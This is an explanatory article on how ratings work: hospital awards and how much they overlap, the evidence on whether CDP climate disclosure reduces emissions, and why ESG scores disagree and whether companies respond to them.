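Real awards go to different shares of hospitals and are not independent of one another. In the 2026 comparison, Becker's Hospital Review counted 5,432 hospitals. Medicare gave five stars to 384 (7.1%) and *Forbes* to 259 (4.8%). Lown honoured 160 (2.9%), and US News named 501 (9.2%). If these awards were independent, the share of hospitals with at least one would be 1 − (0.929 × 0.952 × 0.971 × 0.908), or about 22% (1,197 hospitals).

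The actual number was 965, or 18%. Good hospitals tend to win more than one award, which leaves fewer for the rest. If the raters had agreed as much as possible, every winner would have been on US News's list, and there would have been only 501. If their lists had not overlapped at all, there would have been 1,304. The actual number is closer to 1,304, and 708 of the 965 winners appear on only one list.

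Raters also create more awards by dividing hospital care into categories. In the 2023 data that Badr and colleagues collected, US News rated 1,702 of the 2,384 hospitals (71%) "High Performing" in at least one procedure or condition. These hospitals held about 8,800 such ratings in total. If US News had distributed the same number at random, about 98% of hospitals would have received at least one. The actual share was lower because hospitals rated highly in one category tended to be rated highly in others.

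The number of award categories has tended to grow. US News began naming the best hospitals in each region in 2011. Healthgrades added awards for emergency rooms, maternity care, children's care, weight-loss surgery and gynaecology. The Joint Commission's list of top performers grew from 406 hospitals to 620 in a year. KFF Health News counted more than 1,600 US hospitals, about a third, that won at least one major award in 2012. In some cities most hospitals won, including 21 of 24 around Fort Lauderdale and 19 of 22 around Baltimore.

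The number of hospitals that have won an award grows over time because the lists change from year to year. In one study that KFF Health News cites, only 46% of the top performers named by the information company Thomson Reuters in 2008 had also won in 2007. With that much turnover, a list of 100 hospitals would include 154 different hospitals over two years, and all of them could truthfully call themselves award-winning.

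### What happens when ratings conflict

Raters generally defend their disagreements by saying they answer different questions. In Word & Brown's *Hospital Rating Systems Differ on Best and Worst*, Evan Marks of Healthgrades likens expecting them to agree to expecting a car-safety rating to match a motoring magazine's reviews. This is a good defence of Lown and of US News's focus on difficult cases, but a poor one for two raters that can't agree on how many heart-attack patients survive at the same hospital.

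Some hospitals are better across the board. The Incidental Economist's *Identifying "good" and "bad" hospitals* describes research on hospitals in the best quarter for deaths from publicly reported conditions. Their odds of also being among the best for deaths overall were more than five times those of other hospitals. Two sound ratings of clinical care should therefore agree to some extent, but the correlation between Leapfrog's grades and Medicare's stars was only 0.37.

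When ratings disagree, a hospital's marketing department can advertise the best result and leave out the rest. Most raters allow this, and several charge for it, but Consumer Reports bars hospitals from using its ratings in advertisements. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Hospital ratings* describes billboards, bus posters and direct mail with slogans such as "Rated #1". Andrew Brotman, then chief clinical officer of NYU Langone Medical Center in New York, told KFF Health News that every hospital executive doubts the methods but wants to be on the lists. Not all hospitals advertise their awards, though. Advocate Christ Medical Center in Illinois won praise from five raters in one year and didn't pay to use any of the awards.

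Advertising only the best result makes an award much less informative. Suppose there are 20 raters, and each gives an award to 20% of good hospitals and 5% of ordinary ones, independently of the others. If a patient picks one rater in advance and looks up a hospital, an award is four times as likely at a good hospital as at an ordinary one. But if the hospital picks the rater after seeing all the results, 99% of good hospitals will have an award to show, and so will 64% of ordinary ones, so an award is only about one and a half times as likely at a good hospital. The patient would learn far more from the number of awards the hospital had won out of 20, which the hospital is unlikely to advertise.

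The evidence that patients are confused is much weaker than the titles of these studies suggest. Austin's team and Badr's both warned of confusion, but they compared ratings and did not test readers. No one seems to have shown patients conflicting hospital ratings in an experiment and recorded what they chose. AMNews (2009) reported a Healthgrades spokesman's argument that there was little opportunity for confusion, because the public rarely looked at any online ratings except his company's and Medicare's. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but in a Pew Research Center survey cited by KFF Health News, only 14% of internet users had consulted online rankings or reviews of medical facilities. Those who do use a ranking may look only at the rank, as Pope's patients seem to have done, and never find out that another rater disagrees.

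Conflicting ratings could also weaken the pressure on hospitals to improve. Managers with a bad grade can point to a better one from another rater, and Johns Hopkins warned in *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015) that the conflicts give hospitals little guidance on what to improve. Paul Levy, who used to run a large Boston hospital, worried that a good ranking would persuade some hospitals that their work was done. But managers don't ignore every bad result. Leapfrog's label for prescribing software seems to have pushed hospitals that narrowly missed the top label to improve, even though other raters were giving out awards at the time. That label covered one specific thing that hospitals could fix, and no other rater was giving them a better rating for it.

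## Do companies that answer CDP's climate questionnaire cut their emissions?

The largest study found that companies that answer CDP's questionnaire tend to emit less afterwards, but it doesn't show that answering caused the reduction. Smaller studies have found no clear benefit, and one found that emissions rose at some of the companies that took part. The evidence is more promising when the request comes from a company's customers, who can buy elsewhere.

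### How CDP works

CDP relies on investors acting together, much as the Leapfrog Group relied on employers. *Carbon Disclosure and Decarbonization* (Janzwood, 2017) reports that CDP's founders first wanted investors to ask companies to cut their emissions, but soon decided this was politically unrealistic and had investors ask for information instead. In 2002, 35 investors signed the first request to 500 of the world's largest companies, and fewer than half completed the questionnaire. By 2012, 81% of the companies on a similar list were completing it.

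Each year CDP writes to company boards on behalf of its investor signatories. Companies then report their emissions, the risks and opportunities climate change creates for them, and how they manage both. Signatories can see the answers. CDP expects companies to manage their emissions better once they have measured them, and investors to use the figures when deciding where to invest.

Since 2016 CDP has graded companies by the highest of four levels they reach: disclosure (D), awareness (C), management (B) or leadership (A). Companies that don't answer get an F. The grade mainly reflects how a company handles climate change, so a heavy emitter can still do well. The oil companies BP and Shell both got a B or better in 2016.

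CDP (2026) reports that about 22,100 companies answered its questionnaire in 2025. It scored nearly 20,000 of them and put 877 on its A List for climate, forests or water. The number of companies with an A for climate rose from 346 in 2023 to 751 in 2025. That could reflect better management or more practice at answering the questionnaire, and it doesn't show that emissions fell.

The number of investors backing CDP's requests has fallen while the number of companies answering has grown. CDP had 803 investor signatories in 2017, 640 in 2025 and just over 540 in 2026. According to CDP, the 2026 signatories hold more than $110 trillion in assets and have asked over 43,000 organisations to answer. Requests from customers probably account for some of the growth in answers. In 2025, more than 270 large buyers asked about 45,000 suppliers to report through CDP, and nearly 11,000 companies used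 its shorter questionnaire for small and medium-sized businesses. Large investors own shares in few businesses of that size.

The 2026 questionnaire has new questions about oceans and more about forests, plastics and adapting to climate change, according to KPMG's *CDP releases 2026 questionnaires and deadlines* (2026). CDP still scores only climate, forests and water. Smaller businesses can now get an A for climate, and their questionnaire includes optional questions on forests and water.

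### The largest study

In *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal studied more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. They wanted to know whether investors' requests lead companies to answer CDP's questionnaire, and whether emissions fall afterwards.

CDP publishes the names of its signatories, so Cohen and colleagues could work out how much of each company the signatories owned. Companies were more likely to answer when signatories owned more of their shares. Investors who care about the climate may buy shares in companies that would have answered anyway, so the researchers also looked at differences in ownership that probably had nothing to do with a company's climate policy. They still found the link.

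The researchers also matched companies that had started to answer with similar companies, and found that emissions were lower after companies answered. This second finding is less secure because companies choose whether to answer. A company that is about to close a coal-fired boiler has good news to report, and its emissions would fall with or without CDP. Researchers can match it with a company of the same size in the same industry, but they can't easily find one with the same plans.

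The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. According to IESE Insight's *The power of disclosure to move toward net-zero goals*, they concede that companies might cut their emissions and disclose them to attract money from ESG investors. In that case, investors would still have caused the cuts, but companies would only have used the questionnaire to advertise them. The researchers have also become more careful in describing their results. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do Institutional Investors Request Climate-Related Disclosures?* (2022), they wrote that signatories "induce" companies to disclose and use the information to encourage cuts, but in their later summary they wrote that investors' demand "is associated with" more disclosure and lower emissions.

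CDP's *Why disclose environmental data?* claims that companies cut their direct emissions by 7% to 10% within two years of disclosing at an investor's request, but it doesn't name a study or say what the companies were compared with. CDP also reports that organisations with climate transition plans cut emissions by 8.3% a year, compared with 3.9% for those without. Organisations that write such plans presumably already intended to cut emissions, so this comparison can't show that the plans caused the difference.

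Cohen and colleagues found two ways investors might have used the answers. After the largest emitters answered, investors were more likely to raise environmental matters with them and held fewer of their shares. Selling could backfire, because heavy emitters have a reason not to answer if doing so leads investors to sell, and investors who have sold their shares can no longer vote at the companies' annual meetings.

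Both main findings concern whether a company answers CDP's questionnaire at all. They aren't evidence about the effect of CDP's grades, such as whether a C makes a company cut its emissions more than a B does.

### Studies with less encouraging results

Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues (2016), in *Are Corporate Carbon Management Practices Reducing Corporate Carbon Emissions?*, used companies' answers to CDP for 2009 and 2010 to test whether common carbon management practices reduced emissions. They found "little compelling evidence" that they did. They suggested as possible reasons that companies might not have reported their data in a standard way, that the practices might take time to work, or that the practices might not be designed to have much impact.

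Poor data and delay are both plausible explanations, since two years is a short time to rebuild a factory or replace a fleet of lorries. If the third explanation is right, CDP has a more serious problem, because companies need good management practices to get its higher grades.

*Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) examined companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 2011 to 2016. During those years, a planned federal climate rule, the Clean Power Plan, put pressure on heavy emitters. To reduce self-selection bias, the researchers used this pressure to model which companies chose to take part in CDP. Total emissions rose at companies that had carbon management practices but no outside audit of their figures. Companies with good figures may be more willing to pay for an audit, so this doesn't show that an audit would have lowered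 emissions at the unaudited companies.

The same study found that companies in consumer industries took part in CDP at high rates regardless of their emissions, which the study called "cheap talk". In industries with high emissions, companies that were already efficient used CDP to show regulators and others that they were leaders. Both findings suggest that answering CDP may do more to publicize a company's record than to change it.

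Companies often value the publicity. In research described by UCLA Anderson Review, 37% of companies said the main benefit of collecting and reporting climate information was to their brand and reputation, and 55% said their public relations and communications staff used the information. But a third of information technology companies said they had also identified many more projects that could reduce emissions.

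Answering CDP's questionnaire doesn't guarantee that a company will cut its emissions. CDP's *Pace of decarbonisation by UK businesses falls by a third* describes an analysis of 1,797 UK organisations by the consultants Bain & Company, in which nearly two-thirds of companies reported higher total emissions in 2023 than in 2022. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether their emissions would have risen more if they hadn't answered.

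### Why emissions figures can point in different directions

The S&P 500 study found that total emissions rose at some companies, but that companies with basic transparency became more efficient by one measure of emissions intensity. Emissions intensity is emissions divided by a quantity such as revenue or output, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

The table shows an invented steelmaker that produces 10% more steel in the second year, while the price of steel rises from $800 to $1,000 a tonne. It forgets to include one of its plants in its first-year report.

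| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions (tonnes) | 200,000 | 209,000 | +4.5% |
| Emissions per tonne of steel | 2.0 | 1.9 | −5% |
| Emissions per $1 million of revenue | 2,500 | 1,900 | −24% |
| Emissions the company reports | 180,000 | 209,000 | +16% |

The steelmaker became slightly more efficient but made more steel, so its total emissions rose. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell much further than emissions per tonne of steel, mostly because steel prices rose. Reported emissions rose sharply because the company corrected its figures to include the plant it had previously left out.

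Total emissions matter most for the climate, but emissions per unit of output are often better for judging whether a rating changed a company's behaviour, because they remove the effect of growth. Revenue is a convenient measure of output because every company has some, but it is a poor one in industries with volatile prices. Hastreiter (2025) avoided it for this reason in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, which studies Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large emitters to act.

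The answer also depends on which emissions a company counts. Scope 1 covers emissions from its own sites and vehicles, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those of its suppliers and of the people who use its products. A company that hires a contractor to do its most polluting work lowers its Scope 1 emissions and raises its Scope 3 emissions by a similar amount. A company can also lower its own total by selling a polluting plant, even if the buyer runs it as before.

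Another difficulty is that studies of disclosure need emissions data from before a company began to report. Commercial data firms often estimate these figures from the company's industry and size. A company that knows it emits less than the estimate has a good reason to publish its real figure. When it does, the data will show a fall in emissions even though the company has changed nothing.

### Do requests from customers work better?

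CDP started its Supply Chain programme in 2007. A customer gives CDP a list of its suppliers, and CDP asks them to complete the questionnaire. Suppliers also divide their emissions among the customers who asked, in an extra set of answers that only those customers can see. Suppliers may decline, but some customers write the request into contracts or offer cheaper finance to suppliers that answer.

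In *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains*, Deng compared suppliers before and after a customer joined the programme between 2007 and 2019, using suppliers with no customers in the programme as a comparison group. One version of the analysis included 2,161 suppliers with a participating customer and 7,157 without. After a customer joined, suppliers' Scope 1 emissions fell by 6.9% to 8% relative to the comparison group.

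This design has an important advantage over comparing companies that answer with those that don't, because suppliers with good news can't put themselves in Deng's first group by answering. A supplier enters that group when its customer joins, whether or not the supplier answers.

The effect was stronger where customers used the data in their decisions and where suppliers had less bargaining power, for example because several of their customers had joined. This is consistent with suppliers responding to pressure. Suppliers also stood to gain, since they attracted more customers afterwards.

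Deng's paper is still a preliminary draft. Customers that join CDP may also press their suppliers in other ways, for example by sending engineers to help them save energy. The emissions figures come from Trucost, a data firm that estimates emissions for companies that don't publish them, so some of the apparent fall could come from suppliers replacing an estimate with their own lower figure. Deng also notes that CDP doesn't verify suppliers' answers, although it asks whether anyone else has.

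### Can investors persuade silent companies to answer?

CDP also runs a Non-Disclosure Campaign, in which investors write directly to companies that haven't answered. Reggiori Wilkes (2023) of Reuters reports that 388 of the nearly 1,500 companies contacted in 2022 answered, and that CDP said direct contact made a company 2.3 times more likely to disclose. About 26% of the contacted companies therefore answered, which implies a rate of about 11% among those that investors didn't contact. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the campaign would account for roughly 220 of the 388 answers.

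The two groups may well have differed. In the 2023 campaign, 288 financial institutions chose 1,590 companies from a list of those that hadn't disclosed, according to CDP. Investors might have picked companies they owned large stakes in, or companies whose managers had already shown some interest. CDP could measure the letters' effect by choosing at random which companies on the list receive one, then tracking both groups' emissions with records that don't depend on the companies' answers.

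The campaign has had little success with fossil-fuel companies, which arguably matter most. According to Sustainable Investor's *CDP*, only 8 of the 104 that investors targeted in one round disclosed, and investors had the least influence in North America. Fossil-fuel companies may expect disclosure to bring awkward questions and drive away investors, with no benefit in return.

Investors in the campaign are contacting just over 770 companies in 2026, about half as many as in 2023. CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* states that 1,314 companies disclosed for the first time in the 2025 campaign. That would be more than three times the number that answered in 2022, so CDP may have mistakenly given the number of companies that investors targeted instead.

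### What a UK law and Climate Action 100+ reveal about CDP

CDP asks companies to measure their emissions, lets others see the results and puts investor pressure on the companies, so it is hard to tell which of these affects emissions. A UK reporting law helps to separate them because it made companies publish their emissions without any request from investors. Climate Action 100+ also helps, because it put investor pressure on companies whether or not they already published their emissions.

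Since October 2013, UK companies listed on major stock markets have had to publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026) reviews the main studies of this requirement's effects. In one of them, UK companies cut their Scope 1 emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. That estimate is unusually reliable because it uses independently verified plant-level figures from the EU's carbon market. However, UK power producers also faced an extra charge on their emissions in those years, so the law's effect is harder to isolate.

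More than two-thirds of the UK companies in that study already took part in CDP. In unpublished work that Witney also reviews, Jouvenot and Krueger looked only at companies that had disclosed voluntarily before the law. They found that these companies' emissions fell by 16% relative to other companies, and their emissions intensity by 21%. The law therefore seems to have prompted cuts that voluntary disclosure had not, perhaps because it put every listed company's figures in its annual report, where competitors could easily compare them.

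But Witney finds no causal evidence for that or any other explanation. Investors may have pressed for cuts, or managers may have noticed ways to save energy once they had to collect the figures. The studies disagree even about how companies made the cuts. Witney also describes the fall as lasting but probably not repeatable, since companies are likely to have made the easiest cuts first.

Tang and Demeritt were more sceptical in another study that Witney reviews. Among 139 companies, 72% changed their emissions by less than 10% between 2014 and 2015. This is largely consistent with an average cut of 8%, which would also consist mostly of changes below 10%.

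Climate Action 100+ began in December 2017 by targeting the 100 listed companies with the largest emissions, according to CDP's data. Six months later it added 61 "Plus" companies without publishing a clear rule for choosing them. Companies couldn't volunteer or opt out. Hastreiter calculates that the coalition's members together owned an average of 4% of each target company in 2017 and 19.5% in 2023, which gave them far more influence than any one member would have had alone.

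Hastreiter compared the targeted companies with other large emitters in the same industries. He measured emissions per unit of output, including Scope 3 emissions where these were important. He found no significant effect on emissions or climate disclosure. The targeted companies did set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but not short-term ones, so a company can satisfy investors now and leave most of the work to later managers.

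Even the effect on targets came mainly from the "Plus" companies, which investors may have chosen because they were already likely to improve. In the latest version of *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, Hastreiter (2026) reports that the coalition influenced only this group's targets. He works for a research centre that supplies data to Climate Action 100+, so he had no obvious interest in finding that the coalition achieved so little. He cites a more favourable result from Chuah and colleagues, who found that targeted companies reduced their emissions intensity, but they calculated intensity by dividing emissions by a financial measure.

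Hastreiter's results fit poorly with the idea that CDP's signatories lower emissions by talking to managers, but the two groups of companies are quite different. Cohen and colleagues studied thousands of companies, many of which could probably save energy cheaply, while Climate Action 100+ targets steelmakers, oil companies and others that would have to rebuild their plants or change what they sell to cut emissions. Investors might persuade a retailer to replace its lighting but fail to persuade an oil company to produce less oil. It is also possible that many of the companies Cohen and colleagues studied were going to cut their emissions anyway and answered CDP because they had good news to report.

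## Why do ESG scores disagree, and do companies respond to them?

CDP asks companies only about the environment, while ESG raters combine environmental, social and governance matters in one score. ESG raters disagree with one another much more than credit raters do, mainly because they measure the same things in different ways. When MSCI, the largest ESG rater, changes a company's grade, some funds trade the shares and the price moves. There is much less evidence that companies then pollute less or treat their staff better.

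### What an ESG score claims to measure

MSCI's ESG scores mainly assess how well a company manages the environmental, social and governance risks that could cost it money, though many people would take a high score to mean that the company does little harm. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) describes the method. MSCI scores companies on 37 issues, such as carbon emissions and corruption, and considers both how exposed a company is to each issue and how well it manages that exposure. It gives more weight to issues it thinks matter financially, compares the result with those of other companies in the same industry, and puts it on a scale from 0 to 10. It then divides the scale into seven equal bands, graded from CCC to AAA.

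Suppose two factories take the same amount of water from rivers in dry regions. One country is about to charge for water, while the other will keep it free. Both factories do the same harm, but only the first faces a financial risk, so a rater concerned with risk has little reason to mark down the second. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an industry in which child labour makes no difference to profits. A rater that sells scores to investors could justify ignoring child labour in that industry.

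The scores are even easier to misread because they compare companies within an industry. An oil company rated AAA manages its risks better than most oil companies, but it may do far more damage than a software company rated B. A company's grade can also rise or fall because its rivals changed.

Harm is hard to measure too. Berg, Jay and colleagues imagine that Amazon opens a data centre in a small town and buys all the electricity from the local hydroelectric plant, so the town has to buy coal power from the grid. Amazon could report zero emissions from the data centre's electricity, although its arrival caused more coal to be burned.

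### How much do the raters disagree?

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters' overall scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The table shows the averages, with credit ratings for contrast.

| Type of rating | Average correlation between raters |
|---|---|
| Credit | 0.99 |
| ESG overall | 0.54 |
| Environmental | 0.53 |
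| Social | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |

These figures are now old, and raters have changed their methods since, but the researchers got similar results for 2017.

Raters disagree even about simple facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. On taxes it was 0.04, according to Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's 2020 draft of the same paper. On responsible marketing, one pair of raters had a correlation of −0.5, so companies that one rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other.

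An investor who wanted only companies that all six raters placed in their top fifth would have had 15 to choose from. If the raters had agreed perfectly, there would have been 184, and if they had scored companies at random, probably none.

Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters because they all try to predict whether a borrower will default, and they can work from financial accounts that follow well-established standards. In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) points out that ESG raters have no single outcome like default to check their scores against, and he expects them to keep disagreeing.

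### Where the disagreement comes from

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divide the disagreement into three parts. Raters may cover different topics (scope), judge the same topic by different indicators (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weight).

To separate these, the researchers first had to make the ratings comparable. One rater had 38 indicators and another had 282. The researchers sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, with one for each topic that at least two raters measured. They kept any indicator that only one rater used as a separate item. They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get, for example, Moody's score for each company on water.

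Next, the researchers estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category by finding the non-negative weights that best reproduced the rater's published scores. These weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation, so a simple weighted sum describes most of the ratings well. Where a rater had no data for a company in a category, the researchers entered a zero, which assumes that missing data mean poor performance. Leapfrog made a similar assumption about hospitals that skipped its survey.

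Finally, they split the gap between each pair of ratings:

rating A − rating B = scope + measurement + weight

The table applies this to an invented company. The scores are points above or below the average company, and Rater B doesn't consider lobbying.

| | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +20 | 60% | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| Labour practices | −10 | 20% | −20 | 60% | 40% |
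| Lobbying | +30 | 20% | none | none | none |
| Rating | +16 | | −12 | | |

The ratings are 28 points apart. Lobbying adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to A's rating and nothing to B's, so scope accounts for 6 points.

To find how much of the disagreement is due to measurement, we apply the same weights to both raters' scores for emissions and labour practices. We use the averages of the two raters' weights, whereas the researchers estimated theirs from the data. Measurement accounts for 0.5 × (20 − 0) + 0.4 × (−10 + 20) = 14 points.

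The remaining 8 points come from weight. Rater B cares more about labour practices, where both raters think the company is weak.

Barrick Gold, a mining company, is an example from the 2020 draft. Refinitiv rated it slightly above average, while KLD, an older rater that MSCI bought in 2010, rated it well below. The gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, of which 0.77 came from measurement, 0.42 from weight and 0.41 from scope. Different scores for executive pay accounted for about a third of the gap.

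Across all the ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The small share for weight is surprising, because changing the weights alone can move many hospitals into or out of the top tenth of Medicare's ratings. ESG raters also have different priorities, and KLD and Moody's shared none of their three most important categories. But ignoring a category is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the researchers count that as scope. Scope and weight, which both concern what matters rather than how well a company does, together account for 44% of the disagreement.

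The exact shares depend on the method. MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* reports that an early draft covering five raters put weight at 13%. A second calculation in the 2020 draft found scope and measurement about equally important. The shares also depend on the choice of categories. If one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits, the researchers call the difference measurement, but it could also mean that the raters care about different things. Had the researchers matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all of the disagreement to scope. However, they got similar results with another organisation's list of 26 broader categories. It is fairly safe to conclude that weight matters least, but not that 56% of the disagreement is about facts.

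If raters agreed on scope and weight, their scores would be only a little closer. In the 2020 draft, the researchers imposed the same categories and weights on all the raters, and the average correlation between their scores rose from 0.54 to 0.63, after a statistical adjustment.

### The rater effect

Some differences in measurement are systematic. If a rater gives a company a high score in one category, it tends to give the same company high scores in others. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon call this the rater effect. It resembles the halo effect in staff appraisals, where a manager who likes someone gives them higher marks on everything.

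Some companies are good at most things, so the researchers had to separate a company's actual performance from the rater's opinion of it. They first measured how much of the variation in category scores was explained by the company and category being scored. Adding each rater's overall view of each company explained another 15% of the variation. A company that was good at everything would not produce this result, because all the raters would score it highly.

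The researchers suggest two causes. Raters usually assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company may judge all its policies favorably. Some raters also refuse to give a good score on any question a company leaves blank, whatever the company does in practice. A company that leaves many questions blank would do badly with those raters in many unrelated categories.

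The rater effect may also help explain why the weights matter so little. If a rater gives a company similar scores in every category, changing the weights hardly affects the total.

### More disclosure and rewritten scores

Publishing more data may not end the disagreement. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Yet Berg told MIT Sloan that when a company doesn't disclose a figure, such as the number of women in management, raters use a substitute that may be misleading.

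The researchers also found more disagreement about outcomes than about policies. This makes sense, because raters can easily agree that a company has a safety policy, but if it reports 40 injuries, they have to decide whether that is a lot. Without a shared standard, each new figure gives them something else to disagree about. Raters' scores for secretive companies may match only because they all give a low default score when data are missing.

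Berg, Jay and colleagues want regulators to standardise what companies report, but not the ratings. Standard reports would make the facts easier to establish, but raters would still have to make judgements, such as how many injuries are too many.

A rater can also change its scores for past years. *Do firms care about ESG ratings* (2024) explains that when Refinitiv revised its method in 2020, its historical scores changed too. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared the old and new versions in *Is History Repeating Itself?* Companies with higher scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten scores could conclude that it would have made money, although nobody had those scores at the time. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel left Refinitiv out of their study because of concerns about its historical data.

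### Are the scores still useful?

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon have done more than most to document the disagreement, but they also defend some of it. With Jay, they argue in *The Signal in the Noise* that no single set of weights can represent everyone's values. They use an old puzzle about voting, which works equally well with ESG topics. Suppose three investors rank their priorities like this:

- climate, labour, corruption
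- labour, corruption, climate
- corruption, climate, labour

Two of the three put climate above labour, two put labour above corruption, and two put corruption above climate. Majority voting therefore cannot rank the three issues. A regulator that set standard weights would have to impose some people's priorities on others, and would give companies a fixed formula to exploit.

This is a good defence of disagreement about which issues to include and how to weight them, provided that investors know whose priorities a rating reflects, but it does not excuse disagreement about facts such as who chairs a board.

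Disagreement doesn't make the scores worthless either. If a score is a company's true quality plus random error, the error makes any link between quality and stock returns look weaker than it is. In the simplest case,

estimated effect = true effect × share of the variation in scores that is signal

Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, corrected for this by using other raters' scores to isolate what they shared with the score under study. The estimated effects then grew by a median factor of 2.1. By the formula above, this would mean that about 48% of the variation was signal (1 ÷ 2.1) and 52% was noise. *The Signal in the Noise* gives a higher estimate of the noise, at more than 60%.

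The correction works only if raters make their mistakes independently. Some evidence now suggests that they don't. MSCI seems to adjust its scores partly in response to those of other raters. Shared mistakes would look like signal, so the real share of noise could be higher than estimated.

A link between ESG ratings and stock returns doesn't show that highly rated companies do less harm. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the Wrong Firms*, conclude that investors worsen overall sustainable performance when they shift money towards companies with high ESG ratings, because the ratings are inflated.

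### Do investors act on the scores?

Investors seem to act on MSCI's ratings. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied 4,679 changes in MSCI's grades for 3,665 US companies between 2013 and 2020. They looked at US share funds whose names or strategies included words such as "ESG", "green" or "responsible", and used a form of difference-in-differences to compare companies whose grades changed with those whose grades did not. These funds owned 17.1% more of a company two years after an upgrade than just before it, and 13.1% less two years after a downgrade. The study found no sign of either trend in the year before the change.

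The funds adjusted their holdings slowly and reacted about as much to small changes in the underlying score as to large ones. The researchers infer that managers were mainly keeping their funds within ESG rules rather than responding to new information about the companies.

Share prices moved gradually as well. In the year after a downgrade, shares returned 2.37% less than expected. Upgrades had a smaller positive effect.

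The funds owned too little stock for their own trades to explain much of that fall in price. Before a downgrade, they held an average of 0.059% of a company's shares. For a company worth $10 billion, cutting that holding by 13.1% means selling about $770,000 of stock, while a 2.37% fall in price takes $237 million off the company's value. Other investors may also have followed MSCI, or the downgrades may have come alongside other bad news. The researchers did check whether scandals could explain the change in fund holdings and thought it unlikely.

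ESG ratings may affect lenders too. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Fabisik, Ryf and colleagues (2023) studied companies whose ESG ratings fell because a rater had changed its method. These companies then paid more to borrow than others did, and changes in their credit risk did not explain the difference. This is better evidence that the rating itself mattered, because the companies had done nothing to cause the downgrade.

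A 2026 working paper suggests that MSCI deliberately avoids some changes of grade. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes how Berg and three other researchers used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct scores for about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022, then compared them with the scores MSCI published after its internal committees had reviewed them. The published scores bunched just below the cutoff for a higher grade and just above the cutoff for a lower one, but the reconstructed scores did not. The committees therefore seem to have prevented some upgrades and downgrades.

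MSCI has a commercial reason to make these adjustments, since its customers are investors, who have to pay to trade shares when grades change. The adjustments were also larger when a new grade would have put MSCI at odds with another rater. That rater later revised its past scores, which let the researchers check whether both had just reacted to the same news. MSCI's adjustments followed the scores the other rater had published at the time, not the revised ones.

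Only 24.3% of the annual reviews led to a new grade. This is weaker evidence than the bunching, because most companies may not have changed enough to deserve a different grade.

The researchers found that shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade, but found no such fall when MSCI held a downgrade back. They conclude that holding back downgrades deprived investors of a warning and left them with overpriced shares. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that funds use the ratings mainly to follow rules. If prices fall because investors react to the letter grade itself, a company that keeps its grade may not be overpriced.

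### Do companies change?

The most encouraging evidence comes from an old study by Chatterji and Toffel, who used KLD's environmental ratings to test their prediction about poorly rated firms. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did, particularly if they were in heavily regulated industries or could improve cheaply. The study can't show whether companies still respond this way now that several raters compete for their attention.

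Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found much less evidence that companies respond to ESG ratings. Investors who favour highly rated companies could make it cheaper for those companies to raise money and grow, or could persuade the others to improve. But the researchers found that upgrades and downgrades had no effect on companies' investment in buildings and equipment over the next two years, and no significant effect on how companies managed environmental or social matters.

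Governance was the exception. Companies improved it somewhat after a downgrade and let it weaken after an upgrade. The researchers suggest that governance may be cheaper and less controversial to change. Appointing an independent chair, for example, is much easier than rebuilding a steelworks. Regression to the mean could also produce this pattern. MSCI itself supplied the governance scores, so part of the improvement may exist only in its data.

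Some companies also improve mainly in what they report. When rating criteria changed, companies reported improvements, but Cornaggia and Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* found no evidence of real changes behind them.

### How disagreement weakens the incentive to improve

A company that can afford only one project may raise its score with one rater but not with another. In 2014, for example, better management of climate risk would have counted heavily with KLD, while Moody's gave more weight to diversity. If managers can't tell which score investors will use, they have less reason to spend money on improving any of them. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also warn against tying a chief executive's pay to one rating, because the executive could raise that score and neglect what the rater doesn't measure.

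Disagreement between raters matters less if investors all use the same one, as US funds with an ESG strategy nearly did. When Berg, Heeb and Kölbel tested five raters' scores together, only MSCI's helped to explain which companies these funds owned. A company that wants these funds to buy its shares can therefore ignore the other four raters.

But MSCI's grades also give companies a rather weak incentive. Each grade covers about 1.4 points of the ten-point scale, so a company at the bottom of its band has to gain that much on its rivals before its letter improves. The funds respond mainly to the letter, and MSCI's committees seem to keep some companies just below the next grade. A company could therefore improve enough to qualify for an upgrade under MSCI's own rules and still get nothing for it.

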